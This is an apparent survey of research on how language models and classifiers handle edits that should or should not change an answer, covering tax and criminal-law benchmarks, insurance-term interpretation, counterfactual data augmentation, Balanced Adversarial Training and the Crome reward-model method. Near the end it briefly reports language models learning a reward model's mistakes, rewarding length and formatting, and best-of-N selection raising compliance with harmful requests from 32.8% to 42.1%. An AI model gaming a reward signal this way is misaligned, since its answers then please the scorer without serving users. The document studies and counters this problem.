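GPT-5 answered 90% of the paraphrased questions correctly, the same as before paraphrasing. It therefore seems to handle harmless edits to a tax case more reliably than edits that change the tax.

### Memorised answers or faulty questions

Kordjamshidi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to memorisation. SARA has been public for years, and a model that has seen its questions in training may recall the answers. To test for this, they showed models an original SARA item among three copies with a few words replaced by synonyms, and asked which one matched the dataset exactly. They corrected for each model's preference for certain positions in the list with the formula

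κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of correct choices and pₑ is how often the model picks that position when none of the options is the original. Gemini 3 Pro scored above 90%, GPT-5.2 about 70%, and GPT-4o between 24% and 29%. The models with high scores generally did better on the original yes-or-no questions and lost more when the numbers changed, while GPT-4o lost nothing.

A rival explanation is that the new questions were harder. For the cases with changed numbers, the researchers wrote false statements by changing the correct tax by 1% to 5%. Rejecting a statement with such a small error requires an exact calculation, whereas a rough estimate is enough to reject one that is off by half. This explanation fits less well when only the rules changed, because the researchers describe reusing the original cases and recomputing the answers, without mentioning a similar adjustment.

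Neither explanation accounts for the whole pattern. The nine models that scored at least 95% on the original questions all scored between 83% and 86% after a change to the rules alone or the cases alone, whether they had done well or only moderately on the memorisation quiz. When both changed, GPT-5 did worse than the much weaker Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 81%. GPT-5 should be better at rejecting a near miss, because it calculates tax far more accurately. On a separate set of questions that ask for the exact tax, it was right 74% of the time after both changes, compared with 9% for Llama.

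Faulty questions could produce this pattern. If the altered text and the altered program disagreed in some cases, a model that calculated correctly from the text would be marked wrong. The solver method would be unaffected, because it runs the same rules that produced the answer key. Manually checking the questions that all nine strong models missed would help settle this.

The questions about exact amounts are a cleaner test of memorisation because they contain no false statements. On these, GPT-5 fell only from 80% to between 74% and 77%, and with about 100 questions, a drop that small could be chance. After both changes, GPT-5.1 fell from 82% to 66% and o4-mini from 59% to 43%. Memorisation may matter more for these two models, but the new numbers may also have made the arithmetic harder.

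SARA+ treats the altered statute as the law, so models are right to follow it, whereas *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) treats following an altered text as a mistake. It asks models 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how pairs of European Union acts affect each other, and supplies versions of the acts with false dates, scope or links between provisions. The prompt allowed models to disregard material that seemed misleading, but they tended to rely on it anyway, and larger models did so more. A model that always follows the supplied text would do well on SARA+ and badly on these questions, so the prompt has to make clear whether the user wants the text applied or checked.

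### Letting a solver apply the rule

With the solver, GPT-5 stayed at 95% whatever changed, but for changed rules much of this stability comes from the experiment's design. The model never read the amended statute. Somebody had already put the new numbers into the program, and the model translated the same cases as before. The experiment shows that GPT-5 can reliably translate the facts of a tax case, including facts with new numbers, but it doesn't show that the model can follow an amended rule from its text.

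Other models were less stable. GPT-4o's score with the solver fell from 92% to 80% when both rules and cases changed. o4-mini's score on exact amounts fell from 85% to 69% when only the rules changed. One possible reason is that an error in translating a case can leave the answer correct under one set of rules but make it wrong under another.

Translating the rules as well is harder. Kordjamshidi and colleagues summarise earlier results by Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, whose system gave no answer when a program failed its checks. Without the hand-coded rules, GPT-5 computed the right tax in 53% of cases and a wrong one in 13%. With them, it was right in 50% and wrong in 2%. When it answered directly, it was right in 76% and wrong in 24%. A tax adviser might prefer a system that gives no answer in about half of cases to one that is wrong in about a quarter, but people would still have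 to handle the many unanswered cases.

GPT-5 also did worse with the solver on questions without arithmetic, getting about 81% right with Prolog and 90% when it answered directly. Readers can easily tell from a sentence whether a child "lived with" a parent, but that meaning is easily lost when the sentence is turned into a list of formal facts.

### Changed facts in criminal cases

In criminal law, a single fact can decide whether there was a crime. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built 11,478 pairs of Chinese cases covering 261 charges. In the first case of each pair, the facts establish the charge. The second changes one decisive condition, such as what the defendant did or whether the act was unlawful, so that the charge fails. Models often still gave a guilty verdict in the changed case, a form of excess invariance that the researchers call guilty bias.

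They also removed evidence from 270 other cases. When a case had too little evidence, or only an accusation, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B-Base still found the charge established 63% of the time in one collection and 85% in another. It wrongly rejected only 3% to 4% of the cases with enough evidence.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the pairs did not remove the bias. The model reached about 99% accuracy on new pairs made in the same way, but on the cases with missing evidence, its rate of unsupported guilty verdicts rose to between 94% and 97%. The model had probably learned to recognise traces of the rewriting, which those cases lacked. PROSE, a method that changes some of the model's weights while penalising damage to correct verdicts, reduced the rate to between 46% and 50%.

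*Which Changes Matter?*, in which Chen and colleagues defined the invariance rate and change alignment, covers both decisive and irrelevant changes to Chinese criminal cases. The model has to list the articles of the criminal code that apply. The edits that should change the answer alter facts such as the amount stolen, the harm done, whether the defendant acted on purpose, or whether there was self-defence. The edits that should not change it include rewording the facts or changing the level of the court or the defendant's gender, wealth or education. Another group of edits adds misleading material, such as a made-up legal authority or a demand for a particular verdict.

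The researchers also built LexGuard, which works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the criminal code into logical conditions in advance. Automatic checks look for contradictions and test the conditions on known cases.
2. Two copies of a language model read the case, one as prosecutor and one as defence lawyer. Each extracts facts and proposes articles.
3. The system matches the facts to the conditions of each proposed article.
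4. Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, rejects the articles whose conditions fail. If the two sides' facts conflict, Z3 identifies the conflict and the system tries again.

In the paper's worked example, a man named Gong sold 2 grams of methamphetamine for 1,000 yuan. Z3 checks the sentencing rules for drug trafficking from the most severe down. The first requires a large quantity or severe circumstances, the second 10 to 50 grams, and the third a small quantity with serious circumstances. None fits, so the fourth applies, with a sentence of up to three years. If an edit changed "2 grams" to "20 grams", the second rule would apply and the minimum would be seven years. Changing Gong's gender would have no effect at this stage, because none of the conditions depends on it.

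LexGuard uses GPT-5.2, so the fair comparison is with GPT-5.2 alone.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 with a reasoning prompt | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change alignment | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Exactly the right articles after a decisive change | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Invariance under misleading additions | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

LexGuard improved on both kinds of reliability, which is evidence against the idea that improving one must worsen the other. The size of the gains is less certain. The paper's appendix redefines change alignment as an average score for matching the new correct articles, which would give partial credit. The detailed results for decisive changes also list fewer than 300 edits, although the dataset has 8,000 pairs.

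An invariance of 0.26 means that misleading additions changed the list of articles about three times out of four. The measure is strict because one different article counts as a change, and cases in the two collections used for this test have four or five applicable articles on average. Some of the changes may also be ordinary variation between runs. In the detailed results, which cover about 30 to 38 cases for each kind of addition, LexGuard listed exactly the right articles in only 5% to 12% of cases before the additions. In the headline results, however, 16% of cases were right both before and after, which is impossible if both figures describe the same cases.

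### What the solver cannot check

Z3 can prove that a conclusion follows from the facts and rules it receives, but it can't check whether those inputs match the case. LexGuard's own example contains such an error. According to the case description, the police arrested Gong, he confessed, and he had a history of administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment. But the prosecutor and defence models both recorded that he had turned himself in and had previous convictions. The system then added that he had served an earlier criminal sentence, which the description doesn't mention. Z3 validly inferred from these inputs that the article requiring heavier punishment for repeat offenders applied.

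Similar errors can make a system with a solver oversensitive. Gong's gender appears in none of the conditions, but changing it could still affect which facts the two language models extract, and the proof of invariance covers only the steps after extraction. A wrong translation can also cause excess invariance, for example if a model fills in a standard fact where the case has an unusual one.

Some legal terms have no fixed boundary. A rule may depend on whether the circumstances were "serious", which must be decided before a solver can apply the rule. LexGuard leaves this decision to a language model, which must choose one value from a list. The model is told to pick the most reasonable default when information is missing and to be lenient about severity. An edit that makes the circumstances slightly worse may therefore have no effect or change the whole sentence imposed, depending on the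 model's judgement, which no proof covers.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the translation carry through to the result, that LexGuard handles statutes but not case law, and that it can't represent deliberate ambiguity. A programmer encoding the Maine overtime law would have to choose whether to treat "packing for shipment or distribution" as one activity or two, and the solver's output would present that choice as the law. A safer design would encode both readings and show the user when they lead to different outcomes.

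### Questions about unsettled meaning

Some American lawyers and judges have proposed asking a language model what ordinary people would take a legal term to mean when its meaning is unclear. Kevin Newsom, a federal judge, raised the idea in a case about whether an insurance policy for "landscaping" covered a contractor who had installed an in-ground trampoline. If the model's answer is to count as evidence, it should not depend on how the lawyer phrases the question.

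Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested 15 models on 138 insurance scenarios. They asked about each scenario in nine ways, such as "is John covered", "is John not covered", "do you agree that John is covered", and a choice between options A and B. They converted every reply into "covered" or "not covered". In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave each answer at least once.

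That result sounds worse than it is, because one different answer out of nine counts as inconsistent. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine versions in 125 of the 138 scenarios. One version asks whether the reader disagrees that John is not covered, which many people would get wrong. But even without the four most troublesome versions, models gave the same answer to all of the other five only a third of the time.

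Some of this inconsistency is excess invariance. Adding "not" to the question reverses which word is correct, so a model that answers "yes" both times has ignored the "not". When those answers are converted to "covered" or "not covered", they appear to contradict each other. Changing "John is covered" to "John is not covered" in the question about agreement shifted the share of "covered" answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama models by about 45 percentage points. Reversing the order of "yes or no" is a purer test of oversensitivity, and it caused far fewer deviations.

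The researchers mostly chose models with little training beyond pretraining on text, because Newsom's argument relied on the amount of text that models are trained on. Newer models give more stable answers. Purushothama and colleagues cite a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues in which GPT-5's answers were fairly stable when it reasoned first, although they still did not match people's judgements well. The review *Speaking of Language* (2026) also concludes that the strongest models are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones but still sometimes give implausible readings.

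Arbel and Hoffman are more optimistic. They report that answers from different companies' models agree with one another more than people's answers do, even when the prompts and settings vary. They also calculate that in a study by Jonathan Choi, three models from 2025 differed from the average human answer by 20 to 24 percentage points, about as much as a typical individual did. That makes a model about as informative as one respondent, while a survey can include hundreds. Agreement between models is also weak evidence of accuracy if they were trained on similar text. In one scenario from *Prompting from the bench*, a sculptor's bathtub cracks and leaks paint through the floor. GPT-4 answered with near certainty that the insurance policy covered the damage, but only 17% of people thought so.

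### Typos and padding from people without lawyers

Benchmark questions about law are usually tidy because lawyers wrote them, but many people in court have no lawyer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites figures showing that at least one party had no lawyer in 27% of US federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019 and in about three-quarters of state cases. People without lawyers make more writing errors and often bury the important facts in a long story.

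To imitate this, Lou and Shin tested three small OpenAI models on 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law school exams. In some versions, they put a typo in every second, third or fourth word. In others, they added scenic description, either 10 or 30 sentences on each side of the question or two sentences after every sentence in it. Both kinds of edit generally lowered accuracy, though more typos did not always lower it further, and the ranking of the models changed. With so few questions and such small models, the rankings could easily change by chance, and the researchers present the experiment as a demonstration.

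The typos were much denser than in most people's writing, and some altered important words, as when "on demand" became "no demand". The added scenery is safer because it has no bearing on any legal question, but it is probably also easier to ignore than the details a real litigant would add, such as a neighbour's earlier insults in a dispute about a fence.

Leaving facts out may do more harm than either. Lou and Shin describe an experiment with a mock online court in which people without legal training reported the relevant details less effectively than lawyers who had the same facts. If a tenant doesn't mention that the landlord never gave written notice, the correct answer to the question as written may be wrong for the tenant. Ignoring noise doesn't recover the missing fact, so a model has to recognize that the rule depends on notice and ask whether there was any.

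## Training classifiers on both kinds of edit

If a classifier mishandles a kind of edit, developers can train it on examples of that edit. The usual method addresses oversensitivity by adding only copies of training examples with synonyms swapped in and the labels unchanged. A model that ignored every small edit would fit these copies perfectly. SAFER, which uses this method, made BERT and RoBERTa worse at detecting opposites.

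A tester can easily miss this drawback. Dong and Qin (2026) measured it in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, using a task where a program can compute every correct answer. The task is like choosing the cheapest set of roads that connects a group of towns, given the price of each possible road. Linking a new cluster of towns to the map by one road doesn't change the right choice among the old roads, but linking it by two creates a loop, which may make an expensive old road unnecessary.

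Dong and Qin trained a network that reads graphs instead of text to keep its answer when a cluster joined the map by one road. Before this training, such additions wrongly changed the answer in 2.91% of cases, and afterwards in 0.52% to 2.02%, depending on the training method. But when a cluster joined by two roads and an old road became unnecessary, the network reacted in only 66.0% to 79.0% of cases, down from 97.6%. Its accuracy on unedited maps hardly changed. It still reacted about 99.5% of the time to another label-changing edit, a price cut on an existing road, so a test using only price cuts would have missed the decline.

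The equivalent precaution for text is to take a model trained on synonym swaps and test it on single-word swaps that change the label. Dong and Qin avoided the loss in the map task by splitting each map wherever one town or road was the only link between two parts, then running the ordinary network on each part. This removed the wrong changes and kept the correct reactions, but language can rarely be split so cleanly.

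### Rewriting examples so that the label changes

The opposite approach adds edited copies that need a new label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to write such copies for *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. Each worker received a film review from IMDb and had to reverse its verdict, keep it coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. One worker replaced "worst" with "wildest" and 3 stars with 8. Another took a review that called the world of Atlantis fantastic and wrote instead that it "is supposed to be fantastic". Such data is called counterfactually augmented because each copy shows how the text would have to differ for another label to be correct.

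The method works by making irrelevant words uninformative. Suppose 80 of 100 reviews containing "horror" are negative, so a model learns to associate the word with negative reviews. The workers edit all 100 reviews to reverse their verdicts but have no reason to delete "horror". The edited copies contain 80 positive reviews and 20 negative ones, so in the combined set the word appears equally often with each label. Kaushik and colleagues found that "horror" and "romantic" stopped predicting the verdict in a simple word-counting model.

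The table gives accuracy for BERT and for a Bi-LSTM, an older kind of network that had learned from no other text.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original reviews | Bi-LSTM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
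| 1,700 of each | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

Replacing half of the 3,400 original training reviews with edited copies raised BERT's accuracy on edited reviews by 9 points and lowered it on original ones by 1.7. Some of the gain may come from the workers' editing habits. A Bi-LSTM trained only on edited reviews did very well on other edited reviews and poorly on originals, which suggests that the workers reused a small set of strong words. BERT could also tell an edited review from an original 77.3% of the time.

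The workers also edited sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection of natural language inference items about everyday scenes. After training on 8,300 pairs, 1,700 of them originals, BERT correctly labelled 64.6% of the test pairs with an edited premise. Its accuracy on these pairs was 44.6% after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs and 54.3% after training on 500,000. On ordinary test pairs, BERT scored 4.3 points lower after training on the data that included edits than after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

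### Why the gain was uneven

These results show that a model can learn to follow the kinds of edit in its training data, but not whether it also gets better at reading unfamiliar text. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the same 8,300 pairs and tested it on MNLI, which draws on more varied sources. It did no better than when trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. Adding the edited copies to the 1,700 originals did help, but so would any extra data. The edited set was also less varied, with only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary set. If editing an example takes as long as writing a new one, the money is better spent on new examples when the goal is to handle unfamiliar text.

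One of their tests, which is directly relevant to oversensitivity, adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, leaving the label unchanged. The model trained on edited pairs did worse on this test than the model trained on ordinary data, and worse even than the one trained on only the 1,700 originals. Counterfactually augmented data usually contains only edits that change the label, so it is as one-sided as synonym training, which uses only edits that preserve it.

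Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, traced the negation problem to the data. Pairs with a word such as "not" in the second sentence were even more likely to be contradictions in the edited set than in the original. A model trained on the edited set therefore relied more on the negation word. It correctly classified 55.7% of the MNLI pairs that contained a negation but were not contradictions, compared with 63.3% for a model given ordinary training.

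They also explain why a narrow range of edits can make a model rely only on the edited words. In their example, the first sentence says that a woman stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second says that the two children near her are eating something, which follows from the first. A worker changes "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence, so that it contradicts the first. The word "two" now appears once with each label, so a word-counting model gives it no weight, as with "horror". But "two" matters, because changing it to "three" would also create a contradiction. The data doesn't show whether workers left a word alone because it was irrelevant or because they thought of another edit first.

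Joshi and He proved a version of this for a simple linear model. If the edits alter only some of the features that determine the label, the model learns to ignore the rest. When the altered features carry too little of the total signal, the model performs worse than one trained on no edits. They then trained RoBERTa on one kind of edit at a time, using 1,400 SNLI examples each time.

| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Tested on inserted words | Tested on changed numbers | Tested on negation |
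|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on replaced words raised accuracy on replaced words but lowered it on every other category in the table. Training on inserted words lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases did less harm, probably because that category includes many different edits.

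Variety therefore seems to matter more than quantity. Accuracy on MNLI rose when Joshi and He added one kind of edit after another while keeping the total at 1,400 examples. When they instead used more of the edited SNLI data, it stopped outperforming ordinary data beyond about 2,000 examples. The results also depended on the model, with edited data about as good as ordinary data for BERT (60.2% and 59.7% on MNLI) but worse for the stronger RoBERTa (70.0% and 73.8%).

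Results were more encouraging on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Edited pairs made up only 683 of the 9,427 training examples, and training on replaced words improved accuracy on all five kinds of edit tested. Accuracy on changed numbers, for instance, rose from 61.0% to 70.8%. One possible reason is that the model could still learn from the thousands of ordinary examples that the unedited words were informative. If so, it may be better to mix a small share of edited examples into a large ordinary set than to train mainly on edits.

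### Edits written by language models

Language models have since made it easier to produce varied edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a model make larger edits than were needed to change the label. In some settings, training on these edits produced a better sentiment classifier than training on human edits. Recent tests generally find that the benefit depends on the quality of the edits.

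*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares several sources of edits for training classifiers that judge the opinion about one feature of a product or service, such as a restaurant's food. Without edited training data, the classifier was right on 62.8% of edited test pairs. Swapping words from a list raised this to 64.1% but slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary text. Edits from a plainly prompted language model raised the score on edited pairs to 68.7%. Edits made under the paper's constraints raised it to 74.6% and increased ordinary accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4%. In *Macro* (2026), which covers several languages, plainly prompted edits lowered ordinary accuracy on both datasets, by 0.8% and 2.2%, while edits from a generator trained for the purpose raised it. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that plainly prompted edits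 generally helped on human-edited test items in one of the same datasets, so a source of edits can lower accuracy on ordinary text and still make a model more responsive to changes.

*Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* also used its 3,000 Gemini-written edits as training data. Adding them to 550,000 ordinary SNLI pairs raised a small model's accuracy on the same 3,000 items from 83.2% to 90.6%, but this gain means little because the model had just trained on those items. On a new set of edits, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 87.9%, a useful gain from half a percent more data. Accuracy on SNLI's ordinary test set held steady at 89%, but this is less reassuring because the 3,000 edits were made from examples in that test set.

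The retrained model corrected earlier errors on 4.70% of the new set and made new errors on 1.73%. In one of the new errors, the first sentence describes two children running past a dinosaur in the woods, and the second mentions a local zoo's new animatronic dinosaur. The model called this a contradiction, although the sentences are unrelated. The paper suggests that the edits may have biased the model towards that label, but there were too few cases to confirm this.

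### Balanced Adversarial Training

A classifier can also train on label-preserving and label-changing edits together. Chen and colleagues, whose experiments had shown the damage from synonym-only training, designed Balanced Adversarial Training to do this. It adds four steps to ordinary training:

1. Take a training text x and swap some of its words for synonyms. Call the copy x_f, for "fickle".
2. Swap one word of x for its opposite. Call this copy x_o, for "obstinate".
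3. Run all three texts through the network and take its internal representation of each, a list of numbers from just before the final layer.
4. Adjust the network so that the representation of x_f moves towards that of x and the representation of x_o moves away.

The method makes the copies at random and doesn't check whether they fool the model, which saves computing time. In its pairwise version, it adds this quantity to the ordinary training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

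α · d(x, x_f) + β · max(0, m − d(x, x_o))

Here d is the distance between two representations and ranges from 0 to 1. The weights α and β set the importance of the two goals, and the margin m is the distance beyond which the opposite copy no longer adds to the loss. For BERT on MNLI, the best settings were α = 1.0, β = 1.2 and m = 1.

The triplet version combines both distances in one term, max(0, d(x, x_f) + m − d(x, x_o)), which depends only on how much further the opposite copy is from x than the synonym copy is. For example, in the Quora question about the difference between analog and digital systems, x_f replaces "digital" with "digitized" and x_o replaces "difference" with "sameness". The distances below are invented.

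| Network | d(x, x_f) | d(x, x_o) | Pairwise loss | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.38 | 1.20 |
| After training | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Ignores every edit | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Reacts fully to every edit | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, for example, the pairwise loss is 1.0 × 0.30 + 1.2 × (1 − 0.10) = 1.38. A network cannot bring either loss near zero by ignoring every edit or by reacting to every edit. With synonym copies alone, only the term α · d(x, x_f) would remain, and a network could reduce it to zero by ignoring every edit.

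The next table shows BERT's accuracy and how often each attack succeeded, so lower numbers are better in the last two columns.

| Task | Training | Accuracy | Synonym attack | Opposite-word attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| MNLI | SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| MNLI | Balanced, pairwise | 84.0% | 26.7% | 35.5% |
| MNLI | Balanced, triplet | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
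| Quora pairs | Ordinary | 90.8% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| Quora pairs | SAFER | 90.9% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Quora pairs | Balanced, triplet | 90.8% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

Compared with ordinary training, the triplet version reduced both failures on both tasks and kept accuracy steady. But it protects much less against synonym attacks than synonym-only training does. On MNLI, SAFER lowered the success of synonym attacks by 26 points, and the triplet version lowered it by only 11. For RoBERTa, the triplet version lowered the success of synonym attacks only from 30.9% to 27.5%, while it lowered the success of opposite-word attacks from 55.9% to 33.0%.

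The weights set the balance between the two goals. When Chen and colleagues raised α, opposite-word attacks succeeded more often, and when they raised β, synonym attacks succeeded slightly more often. Developers can improve on ordinary training against both attacks, but with this method, getting the most protection against one means accepting less protection against the other.

The tests also covered a narrow range of edits. The opposites in training and in the attacks both came from WordNet, so the model was tested on the same kind of edit it was trained on. Joshi and He's results give reason to doubt that the gain would carry over to other kinds. Chen and colleagues tested only the models trained with SAFER, and not the balanced ones, against attacks that add or remove "not". They didn't test changed numbers, such as "30" for "300", or changes of scope, such as moving "only" to another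 part of a sentence.

The added loss also pushes the opposite copy away from the original without using the copy's correct label. If the edit changed the correct label and there are only two labels, as on the Quora pairs, a model that abandons the old label must choose the right one. With the three labels of MNLI, the model can switch to another wrong label, and the attack would still count as a failure. The correct label may also have stayed the same, as when "the weather is great" became "the weather is bad" but the text still invited someone to go outside. Pushing those copies away teaches the model to react to edits that don't change the label, and a synonym attack is unlikely to reveal this.

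Better copies would reduce this problem. *SALAD* (2025) has a similar design but uses a language model to write the label-changing copies, with instructions to change only the words that determine the label.

### Learning from experts' corrections

In some professions, experts already write minimal edits. Reviewers in China check thousands of local and departmental rules each year against the national laws above them, and when a rule conflicts with a law, they draft the smallest revision that removes the conflict. *TypedCSIP* (Liu and Tan, 2026) used such revisions as training contrasts. The data came from LCR-CN, a benchmark in which a classifier reads a higher law A and a lower provision B and decides whether B conflicts with A and, if so, whether the conflict is over responsibility, conditions, sanctions or definitions. Each conflicting provision comes with an expert's revision, B̃.

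Training has two stages. In the first, a BERT-type network learns to give each pair of texts four scores, one for each type of conflict. For a conflicting provision, the loss has three parts:

1. The score for the true type of conflict should be high on (A, B).
2. All four scores should be low on the corrected pair (A, B̃).
3. The other three scores should be the same on both pairs. The loss adds the squared difference for each.

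Suppose a national law caps a fine at 10,000 yuan, a city's rule sets it at 50,000, and the expert changes the city's figure to 10,000. This one edit trains the network to lower its sanctions score while keeping its scores for responsibility, conditions and definitions the same. In the second stage, the network trains as an ordinary classifier with five labels. At test time, it receives only A and B.

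Liu and Tan published their design and criteria before the main experiment and ran each method 18 times with different random starting points. They measured macro-F1, which averages F1 over the five labels so that rare ones count equally. Adding the first stage to the same network raised macro-F1 by 0.92 points with a general Chinese model, from 83.5 to 84.5, and by 1.29 points with a model pretrained on Chinese legal text. A simpler version, which discards the four-score component after the first stage, gained 1.14 points with the general model. When the first stage consisted only of predicting hidden words in the same legal texts, the gain was 0.15, so extra exposure to the texts explains little of the improvement.

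The effect is small, and its size on other provisions is uncertain. The 18 runs account for chance in training but not for the choice of 696 test items. When Liu and Tan resampled the items instead, the 95% interval for the general model's gain ran from −0.41 to +2.25 points. Also, 452 of the test items closely resemble the training data because they share both the higher law and the expert's revision with a training example. On those items, the general model showed no gain and the legal one gained 0.8 points. On the other 244, the general model gained 3.1 points and the legal one 2.4. These gains were greatest for conflicts over definitions, of which there were only 25.

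No competing method had access to the experts' revisions. A developer could add each corrected pair to the training data with the label "no conflict", much as Kaushik and colleagues did with edited reviews, and nobody knows whether the four scores would work better than that. The trained network was also specialised. When Liu and Tan used it to find the relevant higher law for a provision, it ranked the right one first 21 percentage points less often than the general model it started from.

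The evaluation scored the classifier on individual provisions rather than on pairs of original and edited versions, so the gain doesn't show how often the classifier stops reporting a conflict after an expert has fixed the provision, or how often it still reports one after a harmless rewording. The benchmark already contains the revisions needed to test the fixes, and a lawyer would only have to approve a set of paraphrases to test the harmless rewordings.

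## Training reward models and language models on both kinds of edit

Unlike a classifier, a chatbot writes free text, so its developers need another way to mark an output as right or wrong. Many use a reward model, which scores answers to questions. People first compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. Usually, if two answers score R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Developers then train the language model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simpler method, best-of-N, has the model write N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

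Either way, the language model learns the reward model's mistakes. People often prefer longer and tidier answers, partly because those answers tend to be better. A reward model that learns to reward length and formatting themselves will teach the language model to produce them whether or not they help. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, measured a related effect with harmful prompts. When an ordinary reward model chose between two answers from Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, the chosen answer complied with the harmful request 32.8% of the time. This rose to 42.1% when the reward model chose among 32 answers.

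For a reward model, an edit to an answer is label-changing if it makes the answer better or worse, and label-preserving otherwise. The model is oversensitive if adding bullet points raises the score it gives, and shows excess invariance if adding a factual error doesn't lower that score.

### Crome

Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, trains a reward model on both kinds of edit. It starts from about 60,000 pairs of answers in a public dataset, UltraFeedback, and adds new pairs in four steps:

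1. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a question with its two answers and lists five qualities that matter for that question.
2. It rewrites the preferred answer to be worse in one quality, and the rejected answer to be better in one quality, while trying to leave everything else alone. It does this for each of the five. Each rewrite forms a pair with its original, and the better of the two gets the label "preferred".
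3. The method takes two answers to the same question, attaches an unrelated question to them, and labels the pair a tie.
4. An ordinary reward model predicts the label of each new pair. Crome discards the pair if the prediction is within 0.2 of the label, so that training concentrates on pairs the ordinary model gets wrong or is unsure about.

One question in the data asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. Gemini listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the qualities that matter in an answer. It made the preferred answer less accurate by replacing the statement that greenhouse gases trap heat with the claim that they "make the sky brighter". Format matters here because the user asked for a table, but it might not matter for another question.

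Step 3 uses an unrelated question to counter a side effect of step 2. Making an answer more complete usually makes it longer too, so the new pairs could teach the model to reward length. If the question is changed to one about cooking, neither answer is useful, so a preference for the longer one can only come from its style.

The trick teaches the model not to reward style in irrelevant answers, but it doesn't directly teach the model how to treat style in relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues explain that the ties teach a model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. A model that gave every relevant answer a bonus for bullet points would fit those ties perfectly.

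They also tried ties that keep the original question. In one version, a language model paraphrases an answer. In another, it rewrites the worse answer to match the content of the better one but keep its own style. These ties address style more directly, but a rewrite may accidentally change the content.

Let Δ be the difference between the scores of the two answers in a pair. The loss that training tries to reduce is

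sum over preference pairs of −log σ(Δ) + λ · sum over ties of −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ in the preference pairs is the better answer's score minus the worse one's, and λ was 1 in the experiments. (The paper prints the tie term with the opposite sign, which must be a slip, since it would reward large differences.) The table shows the loss for one pair of each kind, with invented scores.

| Reward model | Δ, preference pair | Δ, tie | Preference loss | Tie loss | Total |
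|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts only to quality | 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Gives every answer the same score | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Reacts to every difference | 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 1.55 | 1.60 |

As with Balanced Adversarial Training, neither ignoring every edit nor reacting to every edit gives a low loss.

### What Crome gained

RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. reWordBench applies harmless changes to the same items, such as paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code. Its creators had not released it, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from its description. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers taken from other questions. The table gives the accuracy of reward models that are built on Gemma-2-9B and read both answers together.

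| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 60.0% | 74.6% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 75.2% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 72.7% | 74.0% |

Crome did best on both benchmarks, even though it wasn't trained on the edits in reWordBench. On pairs like those in its own training data, it did no better than the others, so a developer who tested only on such pairs would have missed its advantage.

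Much of Crome's lead over RRM on reWordBench comes from its higher accuracy before the edits. According to the paper, Crome loses 19.8% of its RewardBench accuracy on the harmless edits, only slightly less than the 21.5% that RRM loses.

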